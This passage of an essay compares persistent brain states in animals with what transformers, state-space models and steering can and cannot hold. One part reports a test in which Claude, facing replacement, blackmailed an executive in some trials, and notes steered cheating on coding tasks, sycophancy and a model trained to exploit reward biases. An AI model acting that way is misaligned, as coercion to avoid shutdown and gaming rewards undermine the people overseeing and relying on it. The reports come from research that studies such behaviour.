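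This is evidence against the idea that the neurons only signal arousal, since arousal alone would not preserve the difference between a rat and a sound. The patterns for different threats only partly overlapped, however, which also complicates the idea of a single defensive state. Kennedy and colleagues think threat-specific activity could keep an animal from becoming defensive toward everything.

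Other work suggests that the same neurons affect both defense and feeding. *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state* reports that destroying them impaired predator avoidance, and suggests they have a wider role in defense. According to *Modulation of SF1 Neuron Activity Coordinately Regulates Both Feeding Behavior*, reducing their activity made mice more inclined to eat despite bright open spaces, electric shocks or a frightening smell. Mild stimulation made mice spend less time near food, and the paper links faster firing to escape and defense. The neurons seem to influence whether feeding or defense takes priority, although these experiments did not test whether the shift outlasts the threat.

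### A trough in the activity of many neurons

Neurons in a neighboring part of the ventromedial hypothalamus control aggression. Activating them with light makes a male mouse attack, and silencing them stops the attack. But very few of these neurons are active specifically during attacks. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) suspected that the important signal was in the activity of the whole group.

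If researchers record 100 neurons, the activity at any moment is a list of 100 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with 100 dimensions. Because the activity of many neurons rises and falls together, a few dimensions usually describe most of the changes. An attractor is a pattern of activity, or a set of patterns, that the system moves toward and tends to stay in. In a line attractor, these patterns form a line, and the system can rest at any point on it.

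Nair and colleagues compare the line to the bottom of a trough. A ball pushed up the side rolls back down, but one moved along the bottom stays in its new position. That position could represent a quantity, such as how aggressive the mouse is. In a real brain the line is only approximate, as if the trough sloped slightly, so the ball slowly rolls back toward one end.

For example, suppose activity along the trough has a time constant of 100 seconds and activity across it has one of 5 seconds. An input raises both to 1. Ten seconds later, activity across the trough has fallen to 0.14, but activity along it is still 0.90.

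Nair and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to recordings from six male mice, each of which had encountered other males. They fitted it without data on which behavior the mice were performing. One dimension of the fitted model had a time constant of over 100 seconds, far longer than the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, activity in this dimension averaged 0.30 when a mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 when it mounted him (a mild form of aggression between males), and 0.82 when it attacked.

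The activity stayed high between attacks. An attack lasted about 5 seconds on average, while the periods in which the model detected attack-related dynamics lasted about 80 seconds. After the intruder had gone, the activity faded over tens of seconds. Some mice then met a second intruder, whose arrival pushed the activity out of the trough, but the activity soon returned to almost the same place.

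Mice in which the state persisted longer were also more aggressive. Among 14 mice, the time constant accounted for 77 percent of the variation in time spent attacking. This does not show that persistence makes mice aggressive, because fighting more might lengthen the time constant.

The review *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reports that a male mouse is more likely to attack a second intruder, and attacks sooner, if it arrives shortly after the first has gone. The change fits these recordings, since he responds differently to the same kind of stimulus while neurons in this region are still unusually active.

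Nair and colleagues suggest that the line attractor might represent the strength of a motive to fight, or might accumulate evidence until there is enough to start an attack. Both could be true. On the second interpretation, though, persistence would show only that the mouse was taking time to decide, and would give less reason to think that the rest of the brain had been reorganized.

The team also found a line attractor in the same region when males mated with females, but fewer than 8 percent of the contributing neurons were the same as in fighting, which is good evidence of selectivity. They found no line attractor during either activity in the medial preoptic area, which is important for mating. Neurons there responded quickly and in sequence as the male moved from sniffing to mounting to copulation. So even within the hypothalamus, one region can maintain a steady level of activity while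 activity in another changes with each action.

### Stimulating five neurons at a time

A brain region can appear to maintain its own activity when it is only receiving persistent signals from elsewhere. To rule this out, researchers have to change the activity directly. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, did so in mice with their heads held still under a microscope. These mice couldn't fight, but they could watch other mice fight. In freely moving mice, about 70 percent of the neurons that contributed to the line attractor were the same whether the mouse was fighting or watching.

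The researchers let each mouse watch a fight and then removed the fighters. They used two-second pulses of light, with 20 seconds between pulses, to stimulate five neurons that contributed strongly to the slow dimension. Activity in this dimension stayed raised after each pulse, and the next pulse increased it further.

A long time constant predicts this. Suppose each pulse adds 1 to the activity, and the time constant is 100 seconds. Twenty seconds after the first pulse, 0.82 remains, so the second pulse raises the total to 1.82. After another 20 seconds, 1.49 remains, and the third pulse raises it to 2.49. With a time constant of 5 seconds, only 0.02 would remain 20 seconds after a pulse, so the pulses would hardly add up. In the mice, the activity stopped rising after the third pulse, which suggests that the trough has a limited length.

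When the researchers stimulated five neurons from a faster dimension, the neurons' activity rose and then returned to where it had been. If the researchers had first moved the activity along the trough, it returned to the new position. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither dimension did not affect either. These results are strong evidence that this group of neurons helps maintain its own activity.

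Vinograd and colleagues then stimulated single neurons to see which others would respond. In about 36 percent of the pairs they tested within the slow group, one neuron clearly influenced the other. The stronger these influences were in a mouse, the more slowly the activity had faded after it watched the fight. The strength of the influences accounted for 87 percent of the variation in fading between mice, although there were only eight.

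The team also compared network models with different kinds of signal. Networks with fast excitation could not reproduce time constants of 50 to 200 seconds at the connection densities the team tried. Networks in which each signal lasted about 20 seconds could reproduce them, and with fast inhibition added, they also matched the measured connection density. This agrees with the calculation above, but the researchers inferred the 20-second duration from models and did not measure the signals.

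The experiment is much less informative about how the activity affects the rest of the mouse. The researchers saw no obvious change in behavior when they stimulated the neurons. This could be because a mouse with its head fixed has nobody to attack, or because the activity of these neurons is not enough to make it aggressive.

### Peptides, hormones and worms

*A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling* (Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence for slow signals. The researchers used gene editing in adult mice to disrupt the receptors for two neuropeptides, oxytocin and vasopressin, in the neurons that control aggression. The mice attacked less, the activity of these neurons became less persistent, and the line attractor disappeared. Because the mice were already adults, abnormal development can't explain these results.

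The neurons were only slightly less active overall, and their activity still largely distinguished males from females and one behavior from another. The mice could therefore register the intruder but not maintain the activity he caused. This persistent activity probably contributes to aggression, although the peptides might also promote attacks in some other way.

Hormones can affect whether a line attractor exists. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports that one appears and disappears in female mice over the estrous cycle. The female's receptiveness to the same male also changes over the cycle. During mating, activity along the attractor builds up, remains high when the male pauses, and drops soon after he ejaculates. This is one of the few cases in which activity outlasts an interruption and ends at about the time mating is complete. The drop might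 be a response to ejaculation, so a stricter test would check whether the activity continues when mating ends without ejaculation.

Slow chemical signals also maintain behavioral states in much simpler animals. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only about 300 neurons. When feeding, it alternates between dwelling, in which it stays in a small area, and roaming, in which it travels farther, and each state can last for minutes. In 2013, Steven Flavell and colleagues found that serotonin starts and prolongs dwelling, while a neuropeptide called PDF does the same for roaming. Using light to change the activity of cells that respond to serotonin caused long periods of dwelling, and using light to raise levels of a signaling molecule inside cells with PDF receptors caused long periods of roaming.

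Researchers had already mapped the physical connections between the worm's neurons, but the chemical signals in this study did not follow those connections, so the map alone would not have been enough to predict the two states. Dwelling and roaming are both ways of looking for food, and neither has to end when the worm has eaten enough. They are good examples of persistence but weak examples of a state that serves one need at the expense of others.

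### Thirst across the mouse brain

Most of this evidence concerns small groups of neurons. In 2019, William Allen and colleagues recorded from about 24,000 neurons in 34 brain regions across 21 mice to find out how far a state can spread. The thirsty mice had learned that one odor meant they could get water by licking a spout. The researchers kept recording as the mice drank their fill and lost interest.

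While a mouse was thirsty, the odor caused activity that quickly spread through much of its brain. Once the mouse had drunk enough, the same odor had a much smaller effect. The state of the brain before the odor arrived helped determine how the activity spread. When the researchers stimulated thirst neurons in the hypothalamus of mice that were no longer thirsty, activity across the brain shifted back toward the thirsty pattern, and the mice began licking for water again.

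Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to recording a global state as LeDoux describes it. One need affected a large part of the brain, the response to a cue depended on the need, and drinking ended the effect. Stimulating a small group of neurons restored it. But because no food or danger competed with the water, the experiment does not show that thirst gained priority over anything else. It also doesn't show persistence in the sense used here, since the mice needed water until they drank.

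*Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks* describes a similar process in people, based on brain scans. In its model, a small nucleus at the front of the hypothalamus detects the need for water, then influences the intention to drink through three large networks, including one involved in deciding what is important. The order of these steps comes from a statistical analysis of correlated activity. Nobody stimulated or silenced the nucleus, so the evidence that it causes the wider changes is weaker than in mice.

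Zebrafish larvae are small and transparent enough for researchers to observe neurons throughout the brain while the fish swim. In 2020, João Marques and colleagues reported that hungry larvae switch between two persistent states as they hunt. In one they stay in a small area and pursue prey, and in the other they travel farther and hunt less. Certain neurons in the dorsal raphe, a region of the brain stem, remained active throughout the first state. The state also changed how accurately the fish hunted and how readily they responded to prey. But like the worm's states, these alternate spontaneously while the need for food stays the same.

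In a 2025 study, Isaac Kauvar and colleagues gave unpleasant puffs of air to the eyes of mice and of hospital patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In both species, a fast signal spread widely through the brain, followed by a slower pattern of activity. Ketamine reduced the slower activity but left the fast signal largely intact. It also weakened the emotional response, such as keeping the eye partly closed between puffs, without abolishing the reflexive blink.

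The separation between the blink and the later response is evidence that the slower activity does more than trigger a reflex. But "persistent" here means lasting hundreds of milliseconds, whereas the hypothalamic activity in mice lasted tens of seconds or more. Ketamine also affects much of the brain, so the experiment can't show which part of the persistent activity caused the emotional response.

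### When freezing and heart rate come apart

An animal's behavior and heart rate often don't change together, though we might expect them to if a single state controls its defenses. *Centralized gaze as an adaptive component of defensive states in humans* describes how people who expect a threat they can't avoid tend to sway less and have a slower heartbeat, which suggests that they are calming down. But they also sweat more, which makes their skin conduct electricity better and usually indicates that the body is preparing for action.

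The body's response also depends on the stage of a threat. *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention* reports that an animal entering a place where it has met danger before becomes vigilant, with its heart primed for defense. If it then detects an actual threat, it may freeze while its heart slows down. A researcher who treated a fast heartbeat as the sign of a defensive state could therefore conclude that the state had weakened when the animal detected the threat.

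In *Integrated cardio-behavioral responses to threat define defensive states* (2023), Signoret-Genest, Schukraft and colleagues recorded behavior and heart rate together in mice. They distinguished brief microstates from longer macrostates. A microstate is a particular combination of behavior and heart activity, such as freezing with a slowing heart. A macrostate reflects how threatening the whole situation is, and it changes the microstates that occur within it. They also identified neurons in the periaqueductal gray that produce both immobility and the accompanying change in heart rate.

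The review *Cerebellar contribution to the regulation of defensive states* explains that the same behavior can go with different heart responses depending on the state the animal is already in. This could mislead a researcher who combines data from different states. In a hypothetical example, a mouse's heart beats 600 times a minute when it moves around in a fairly safe place and 550 times when it freezes there. In a dangerous place, the figures are 750 and 650. If the mouse freezes mainly in the dangerous place and moves around mainly in the safe one, the combined averages will be nearly 650 for freezing and only a little over 600 for moving. Freezing will seem to raise the heart rate, even though it lowers it in both places.

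So a weak or reversed correlation between two responses is not enough to refute a common state. This could make the idea too easy to defend, since a researcher could explain any combination of responses by adding another state. The explanation is more convincing if the macrostate can be identified independently of those responses, such as by whether the mouse has previously received shocks in that place.

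### How the studies perform on the six tests

The table shows which tests each study supports. "In part" means the evidence is suggestive or covers only some of what the test requires.

| Study | Tests it supports | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues: predators | Persistence, changed response; selectivity in part | The main lasting behavior was staying near walls |
| *Modulation of SF1 Neuron Activity Coordinately Regulates Both Feeding Behavior* | Priority; breadth in part | It does not establish how long the effects last without stimulation |
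| Nair and colleagues: aggression and mating | Persistence, selectivity | They did not change the neurons' activity |
| Vinograd and colleagues: watching fights | Persistence | Stimulation did not visibly change behavior |
| Mountoufaris and colleagues: neuropeptides | Persistence | The results mainly concern one group of neurons and one behavior |
| *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* | Persistence, changed response; termination in part | The drop in activity might be a response to ejaculation |
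| Flavell and colleagues: worms | Persistence | Both states serve feeding |
| Allen and colleagues: thirst | Breadth, changed response, termination | There was no rival need |
| Marques and colleagues: zebrafish | Persistence, breadth, changed response | The states change without the need being met |
| Signoret-Genest and colleagues: heart and behavior | Persistence; breadth in part | The macrostates reflect the context, which may still be present |
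| Kauvar and colleagues: air puffs | Breadth, changed response in part; brief persistence | They did not compare different needs |

No study supports all six, and combining studies is risky because they concern different needs and species. Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025), in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, propose that approximate line attractors may encode the intensity and duration of mating, aggressive and defensive states. Even if this is right, a state's intensity and duration do not show whether it also changes memory or heart rate, or suppresses another need.

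### Movement, arousal and more than one need

Widespread brain activity can reflect movement rather than a motive state. In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues found that even in mice with no task to perform, small movements of the face and body accompanied changes in activity across much of the brain, including visual areas. A thirsty mouse that smells a cue for water starts licking, so some of the activity in Allen's experiment could be related to licking. Licking doesn't easily explain the differences present before the odor, but a thirsty mouse might also sniff more or hold its body differently while it waits.

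Movement is less of a problem for the experiments on aggression. Nair and colleagues found that the mouse's speed, acceleration, facing direction and distance from the intruder accounted for only about 28 percent of the variation in the slow dimension. In the mice that watched fights, movement explained only a small part of the activity. But each of these studies covered just one or two regions. The studies that recorded from the most regions provide the best evidence that such states spread widely through the brain, but they are also the most likely to include activity caused by movement.

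Arousal is harder to exclude, because a thirsty mouse is probably more alert than one that has just drunk its fill, and stimulating the sated mouse's thirst neurons may make it more alert again. Researchers could apply the selectivity test by teaching mice that one odor predicts water and another predicts food, then recording across the brain when the mice are thirsty and when they are hungry. Arousal alone would not make the brain respond most strongly to each odor during the matching need.

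Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, point out that animals are always in several internal states at once. They found that hunger and hormonal state jointly affect whether mice are aggressive toward infants. Two mice that have gone equally long without food may therefore react quite differently to a pup.

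## Whether a feedforward network can hold such a state

In the mouse hypothalamus, activity outlasts a threat partly because neurons excite one another. A feedforward network has no path by which its units could do this, which suggests a simple argument that it cannot hold a global state:

1. A global state must be able to outlast its trigger.
2. A feedforward network's activity depends only on its present input.
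3. So once the trigger is gone, a feedforward network cannot still be in the state.

The argument works well against a network that labels photographs but much less well against a transformer, although a transformer also has no feedback connections within a forward pass.

### A fox in a photograph

Suppose a feedforward network labels photographs from a camera in a field. One photograph shows a fox, and the next shows only a bush. When the network processes the bush, its activity is the same as if the fox had never appeared, because that activity depends only on the current photograph.

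It is less certain that a global state must be able to outlast its trigger, since LeDoux leaves persistence out of his definition. The network could therefore be said to have been in a very brief fox state while it processed the first photograph. But it also fails the changed-response test, which any global state has to pass, because it responds to the bush in the same way whatever came before.

Now suppose the network receives the latest ten photographs together, taken one second apart. It could learn to label a moving bush "possible fox" if a fox appeared five seconds earlier, and "wind" otherwise. This network still has no feedback path, but it passes the changed-response test, and the fox can affect its output for nine seconds after leaving. The effect then ends abruptly, whether or not the danger is over, because the last photograph of the fox has dropped out of the input.

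The argument therefore confuses a trigger's absence from the environment with its absence from the network's input. After the fox has left the field, the input still contains information about it.

### How the past reaches a transformer

A transformer is like the network with ten photographs, but its input can be far longer. Suppose a language model is repairing software in an agent loop, and the 40th token of its input is part of a warning that the disk will be erased in ten minutes. When the model produces its 501st token, the warning is still in its input, unless the program running the loop has removed old text to save space.

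The key-value cache also stores the results of earlier processing. If the model worked out that the warning was urgent when it read it, later computations can retrieve that result as well as the words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, contrasts the cache with human working memory, which holds little and degrades within seconds. It also notes that brains may keep some items without continuous activity, through short-lived changes in synapses.

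The past also affects the network through its weights, which were set by training. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to get higher scores by exploiting the supposed biases of the systems that score its answers. Activity related to the words "reward" and "bias" appeared even when a user only asked for 17 times 23. This activity is lasting, but no trigger starts it and nothing in the conversation ends it, so it is more like a character trait than a global state.

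If the warning is still in the input, the trigger is arguably still present, as it is for a rat that can still see the cat. A stricter experiment would delete the warning, keep all the later text and recompute the cache. If the model still behaved differently from one that had never received the warning, the effect would have outlasted its trigger, and the model's own later words would have to be preserving it.

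### Information moves up through the layers

A transformer with 60 layers passes each token through them in order. Layer 30 can use what layer 29 computed at that token and at all earlier ones, but nothing from layer 40. A result that first appears in layer 40 can therefore directly affect only the layers above it, at the same token and at later ones. It can affect layers 1 to 40 only by influencing which token the model produces, because that token then enters at the bottom of the stack.

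*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they had taken some Tylenol, that all their pain was gone and that they wanted more. The dose was either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which is life-threatening. When the model processed the number, emotion-related activity in the early layers did not clearly differ between the doses. In later layers, as the model combined the number with its context, terror-related activity rose with the higher dose.

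The early layers can still process the rest of the message differently, because the number itself is in the text. But their processing can't change in response to a later layer having classified the dose as dangerous. In LeDoux's account, by contrast, an active defense circuit makes the sensory areas that feed it more responsive to the threat.

Information about the danger can reach the early layers once the model starts to reply, for example if it writes "overdose". Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry only about 17 bits of information at most, whereas the activity at a single layer consists of thousands of numbers. Over hundreds of tokens, however, the model can write out a long chain of reasoning and use every step of it.

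A trigger can reorganize a transformer, but unevenly. The upper layers can process all later text differently, which can change what earlier text they retrieve and which action the model chooses. The trigger has little effect on the lower layers, which mostly handle simpler features of the text, until the model has written out its interpretation.

### Stored or worked out again?

The program that runs a transformer can delete the cache and recompute it from the text, and the new cache will match the old one apart from rounding errors. One could argue from this that the model has no state of its own and only works out again, at every step, what the text implies.

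However, the same is true of simple recurrent networks. If the recurrent unit described earlier starts at zero, its value at any step can be written in terms of its inputs alone:

h(t) = x(t) + 0.9 × x(t − 1) + 0.81 × x(t − 2) + …

Anyone with a list of the unit's past inputs can calculate its value without having stored it. So being able to recompute a state doesn't show that a system lacks one. The systems differ in whether they need to keep the value itself or the inputs used to calculate it.

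| System | What it needs for the next step | Effect of deleting the record of past inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent unit | One number | None |
| Transformer with a cache | Stored results for every earlier token | None, as long as the cache remains |
| Transformer without a cache | The whole text | The past no longer affects it |

The two transformers in the table produce the same output and differ only in speed. If a global state is defined by its effects on the system, it would be odd for its existence to depend on whether the cache is on. If a global state requires continuous activity, like that of the hypothalamic neurons, neither transformer has one, because nothing is active between forward passes.

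A cache also differs from persistent activity in a brain because it doesn't fade by itself. The activity of the mouse's neurons fades after the rat has gone, but the cache entry for the 40th token is the same at the 5,000th, so a state of this kind can last much longer than a mouse's. The warning about the disk loses its influence only if later computations give it less weight, perhaps because a new message reports that the disk is safe.

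### The same transcript in a fresh copy

Suppose the model has worked for an hour since the warning, and its messages have become hurried and careless. An engineer now gives the whole transcript to a fresh copy of the model on another computer. The copy will assign the same probabilities to the next token as the original would, because the text is the only thing from that hour that affects them.

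This does not prove that the first model was never in any state. Suppose someone could copy a rat's brain and body exactly as they were before it met a cat, and then expose the copy to everything the first rat went through. Chance aside, the copy should end up in the same defensive state. We would conclude that both rats were in the state, and the same reasoning applies to the two models. The fresh model also has to process the warning before the warning can affect it.

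However, a copy of the rat would have to live through the episode to enter the same state, while a copy of the model would need only the written record. A state that depends only on the text and the weights is therefore less tied to one particular machine than a rat's state is to the rat.

The transcript can come from a different model. Gurnee and colleagues took 12 conversations, written by another model, in which an AI assistant gradually stops behaving like Claude. They gave these to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as if it had written the assistant's part. At the start of the assistant's turns, Claude's activity was often related to the words "disclaimer" and "fictional", although "disclaimer" appears in none of the conversations. Claude evidently had not just taken over the state of the model that wrote the text, so the state a model works out from a transcript depends on which model is reading it.

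### The unfolding argument

Unfolding turns a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps into a feedforward one by giving each step its own layer. If the recurrent unit runs for three steps, for example, a feedforward network can multiply the three inputs by 0.81, 0.9 and 1 and add the results.

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) used this fact against theories that tie consciousness to a particular kind of wiring. One such theory, integrated information theory, identifies consciousness with φ, a measure of how far a system's parts act on one another as a whole. In any purely feedforward network, φ is zero. Another, recurrent processing theory, holds that a person becomes conscious of a stimulus only when later stages of processing feed back to earlier ones.

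The argument has four premises:

- Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements, based on people's reports.
- For every recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs.
- If two systems have the same inputs and outputs, no experiment can distinguish them without examining their internal workings.
- Researchers can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the relation between the two is what they want to discover.

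Doerig and colleagues argue that theories that tie consciousness to recurrent wiring are either false or outside science. Suppose surgeons replaced the part of a person's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that had the same inputs and outputs. The person would still report enjoying the sound of rain. If defenders of such a theory accept that the person still hears consciously, the theory is wrong about wiring. If they deny it, no report could count against the theory.

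### How far the match extends

Defenders of integrated information theory had already described a limit to the second premise. According to *Consciousness* (2014), a feedforward network can approximate a recurrent one for computations up to some maximum number of steps, and it usually needs many more units and connections. Doerig and colleagues agree that feedforward networks are usually larger, and they suggest that brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside a skull.

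The limit matters a great deal for persistent states. If a network works in steps of 20 milliseconds, a state that lasts 100 seconds takes 5,000 steps, so the unfolded version needs 5,000 layers. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) distinguishes recurrent networks that engineers could realistically unfold from those they could not. They probably could not realistically unfold a network that keeps an animal wary for several minutes.

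A feedforward network can also match a recurrent one at one moment but not at others. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a small example with four noisy binary units. In the recurrent network, every unit receives signals from the other three. In the feedforward chain, each unit after the first copies the one before it correctly about 70 percent of the time. After two steps, the output of either network agrees with its original input about 58 percent of the time, but φ is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and zero in the chain.

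The two networks no longer match after one step, when their output probabilities differ by up to 48 percentage points, or after three, when they differ by up to 7. To imitate a persistent state, a network must match the original at every delay for which the state lasts, so a match at a single delay is weak evidence of imitation.

### Replies about consciousness, and why global states differ

Defenders of integrated information theory also object to how the argument treats evidence. The blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) describes a reply arguing that Doerig and colleagues assume functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. According to the reply, scientists may use what they know about the inside of a human brain when comparing a human with an unknown system.

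In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer that integrated information theory undermines itself. If consciousness has no effect on what a system does, it has no effect on what people say about their experience. But the theory's starting assumptions come from such reports.

The fourth premise is the least convincing when we apply the argument to global states. LeDoux defines these states partly by how an animal's internal resources are organized, so recordings from inside the brain are legitimate evidence of them, and researchers don't rely on reports of feeling. A feedforward machine that behaved exactly like a frightened rat would not necessarily be in the same state, and researchers could look inside it to check.

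Whether researchers would find a common state depends on how the network was built. A network that only matches the rat's inputs and outputs might have nothing inside that corresponds to one. But if someone made the network by unfolding the rat's brain step by step, it would have one layer for each step. If a group of neurons stayed active for 100 steps, the corresponding units would be active in 100 successive layers. Researchers could change the activity in one layer and observe many effects in later ones, much as they do when they stimulate neurons in mice.

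Doerig and colleagues describe a simple network of this kind, in which one part keeps information available by copying it from each layer to the next. A feedforward network can therefore hold something like a persistent state within a single pass, but only until the last layer. To continue the state beyond that pass, a language model has to use its text or its cache.

### State-space and looped models

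Some language models are partly recurrent within the network. A state-space model keeps a fixed number of values in each layer and updates them at every token. This is much like the recurrent unit, but there are many values, and how fast they fade can depend on the input. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced the best-known example, Mamba, in 2023. Several newer models combine such layers with attention, the mechanism transformers use to draw on earlier tokens.

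A state-space layer can continue from its stored numbers without the earlier text, so the objection that the state is only recomputed from the text no longer applies. In principle, training could also make the layer hold a value long after a warning and reset it when the danger has passed. But in the usual design, information still moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer that detects a danger can't directly change the early layers.

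Looped models address this other problem. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a language model that runs its activity through the same group of layers several times before it produces a token. The output of the group's last layer can therefore affect the first layer on the next pass. However, the loop starts again at each new token, so by itself it doesn't carry a state through a conversation.

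A loop with a fixed number of rounds is also more like an ordinary stack of layers than it may seem. *Going in circles is the way forward* describes work by Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio on residual networks, a common type of feedforward network. These become equivalent to recurrent networks if certain layers share the same weights. The networks Liao and Poggio trained with this restriction did about as well on image recognition tests as networks without it.

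Gurnee and colleagues add that a feedforward stack can do anything a recurrent network could do in the same number of steps, and more, because its layers can differ from one another. Looping matters most for a lasting state if the model also carries the result from one token to the next. A model that did both could store its state and let it affect every layer, which is closer to what LeDoux describes.

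### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for lasting emotional states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a transformer that people actually use. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories about it and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave a direction in the space of possible activity, which they call an emotion vector.

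The vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. When the model wrote during a long programming task that it had already used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient, activity along the "desperate" vector rose and activity along the "happy" vector fell. A shrinking token budget is one of the closest things a language model has to a shortage of food, but a rise at one remark is not a lasting state like hunger.

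Some context carries over. In one test, a user wrote that their marriage had been "really hard" lately in one version and "really good" in the other, then described an anniversary party in identical words in both. While the model processed the shared words, its early layers showed little difference between the versions, but a small difference remained in the late layers and became pronounced just before the model's reply.

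Sofroniew and colleagues also searched directly for a lasting emotional state. They used dialogues in which a character had a particular emotion but might hide it or talk about something else, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activity. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent by chance. But it responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most contained little emotion. The researchers suspect it had learned peculiarities of their dialogues.

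They conclude that if the model tracks a character's lasting emotion, it may do so in a form their method can't detect, or through the key-value cache. The cache would fit another of their results. When a text mentioned a calm friend again, calm-related activity was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, as if the model had retrieved the emotion when it became relevant.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that we may be wrong to expect persistence from a transformer, since it can retrieve what it needs at any time. This is reasonable if we only ask whether an emotion affects later behavior, but retrieval is selective. Someone who has just received terrible news is still sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the model may retrieve nothing sad until the text makes it relevant. A global state should also affect how the system handles things unrelated to the trigger, and there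 is little evidence that emotion vectors do this without outside help.

### A workspace in the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues studied a different set of representations, better suited to coordinating a whole system. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in which a small change in the model's activity would, on average, make it more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They used these directions to list the words the model was disposed to say at any point, including words it never said.

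In the middle layers, the words often name what the model is reasoning about. About 25 of the directions are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in activity. Many parts of the network can use these directions. The researchers compare them to a global workspace, a shared system that, according to one theory of consciousness, makes selected information available to the rest of the brain.

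The researchers changed one of these representations to see which abilities changed with it. While the model was processing a Spanish passage, they replaced the representation of Spanish with that of French. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. It also gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the old currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

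This is good evidence that one representation can affect several separate functions, as the breadth test requires. But its influence did not extend to automatic processing, whereas a global organismic state also changes automatic functions, such as an animal's heart rate.

The same concepts tend to stay active over nearby tokens in the middle layers, but not in the early ones. This is a form of persistence, though the text may be keeping the concept relevant. The researchers also fed the model a mixture of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, while layers from about a third of the way up settled on one country or the other. This resembles an attractor, except that the settling happens across layers instead of over time.

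The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, regard the study as a landmark. But in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they list the near absence of self-sustaining recurrent activity as a key difference from the brain. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, which includes persistence among its six signs of a workspace, finds at most partial evidence of one in the underlying models.

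Writing can make up for some of what the network lacks. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the workspace directions, the model became much worse at solving arithmetic problems directly. It did considerably better when it could write out the intermediate steps instead of keeping them in its activity.

### Steering compared with neuromodulation

Researchers can also impose a condition on a model by adding a vector to its activity as it runs, which is called steering. Like a neuromodulator, a steering vector can influence much of the processing at once without conveying specific information about the world.

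Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude pairs of activities to choose between and steered it while it processed the descriptions of some of them. The "blissful" vector raised the activities' Elo ratings by an average of 212 points, enough that Claude would choose an activity about 77 percent of the time instead of half the time. The "hostile" vector lowered the ratings by 303 points.

In another experiment, the model played an assistant at a company that was about to replace it, and discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 percent of trials in one version of the scenario. Adding the "desperate" vector increased the rate of blackmail, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test.

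Steering toward desperation also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks, sometimes without any sign of emotion in what it wrote. So the same vector affected quite different kinds of behavior, and the model did not have to describe itself as desperate first. This is stronger evidence that the vector has broad effects than a correlation between emotion vectors and behavior would be.

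Its effects are less selective than those of a survival circuit. The "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors all made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong, and the "desperate", "angry" and "afraid" vectors all made it harsher. These results could reflect a general difference between positive and negative emotions rather than states tied to particular needs.

Steering also works differently from a neuromodulator such as noradrenaline, which mainly strengthens existing activity. A steering vector adds activity even when nothing in the text would produce it. The added activity may change how later layers respond to other information, which is closer to modulation, but the experimenter has supplied the signal that an animal would produce by detecting a threat.

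The experimenter also decides how long the steering lasts. Once it stops, the vector is absent from the next token onward, and any further effect has to come from the cached results or the words the model has already written. To build a loop like the one between arousal and a survival circuit, an engineer would have to let the model's own detection of a threat set the strength of the steering, and let the steering change how the model detects threats.

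## Artificial agents built with drives and hormone-like signals

Around 1950, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small robots that wandered a room and returned to a charging station when their batteries ran low. A single switch that turns the robot toward the charger would be enough to produce this behavior. Later researchers tried to give a machine's needs wider effects, either through drives or through signals that work like hormones and neuromodulators. Because designers know every part of such a machine, they can trace what a need changes in it far more easily than in a mouse.

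### Reward as the relief of a need

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to choose those that bring the most reward over time. The designer normally decides what earns reward, but Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, calculate reward from the agent's internal condition.

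Their agent has several internal variables, such as energy and temperature, each with an ideal value or set point. Its drive is its overall distance from the set points, and its reward is the amount by which an event reduces that distance:

drive = (sum of each deviation to the power n)^(1/m)

reward = drive before − drive after

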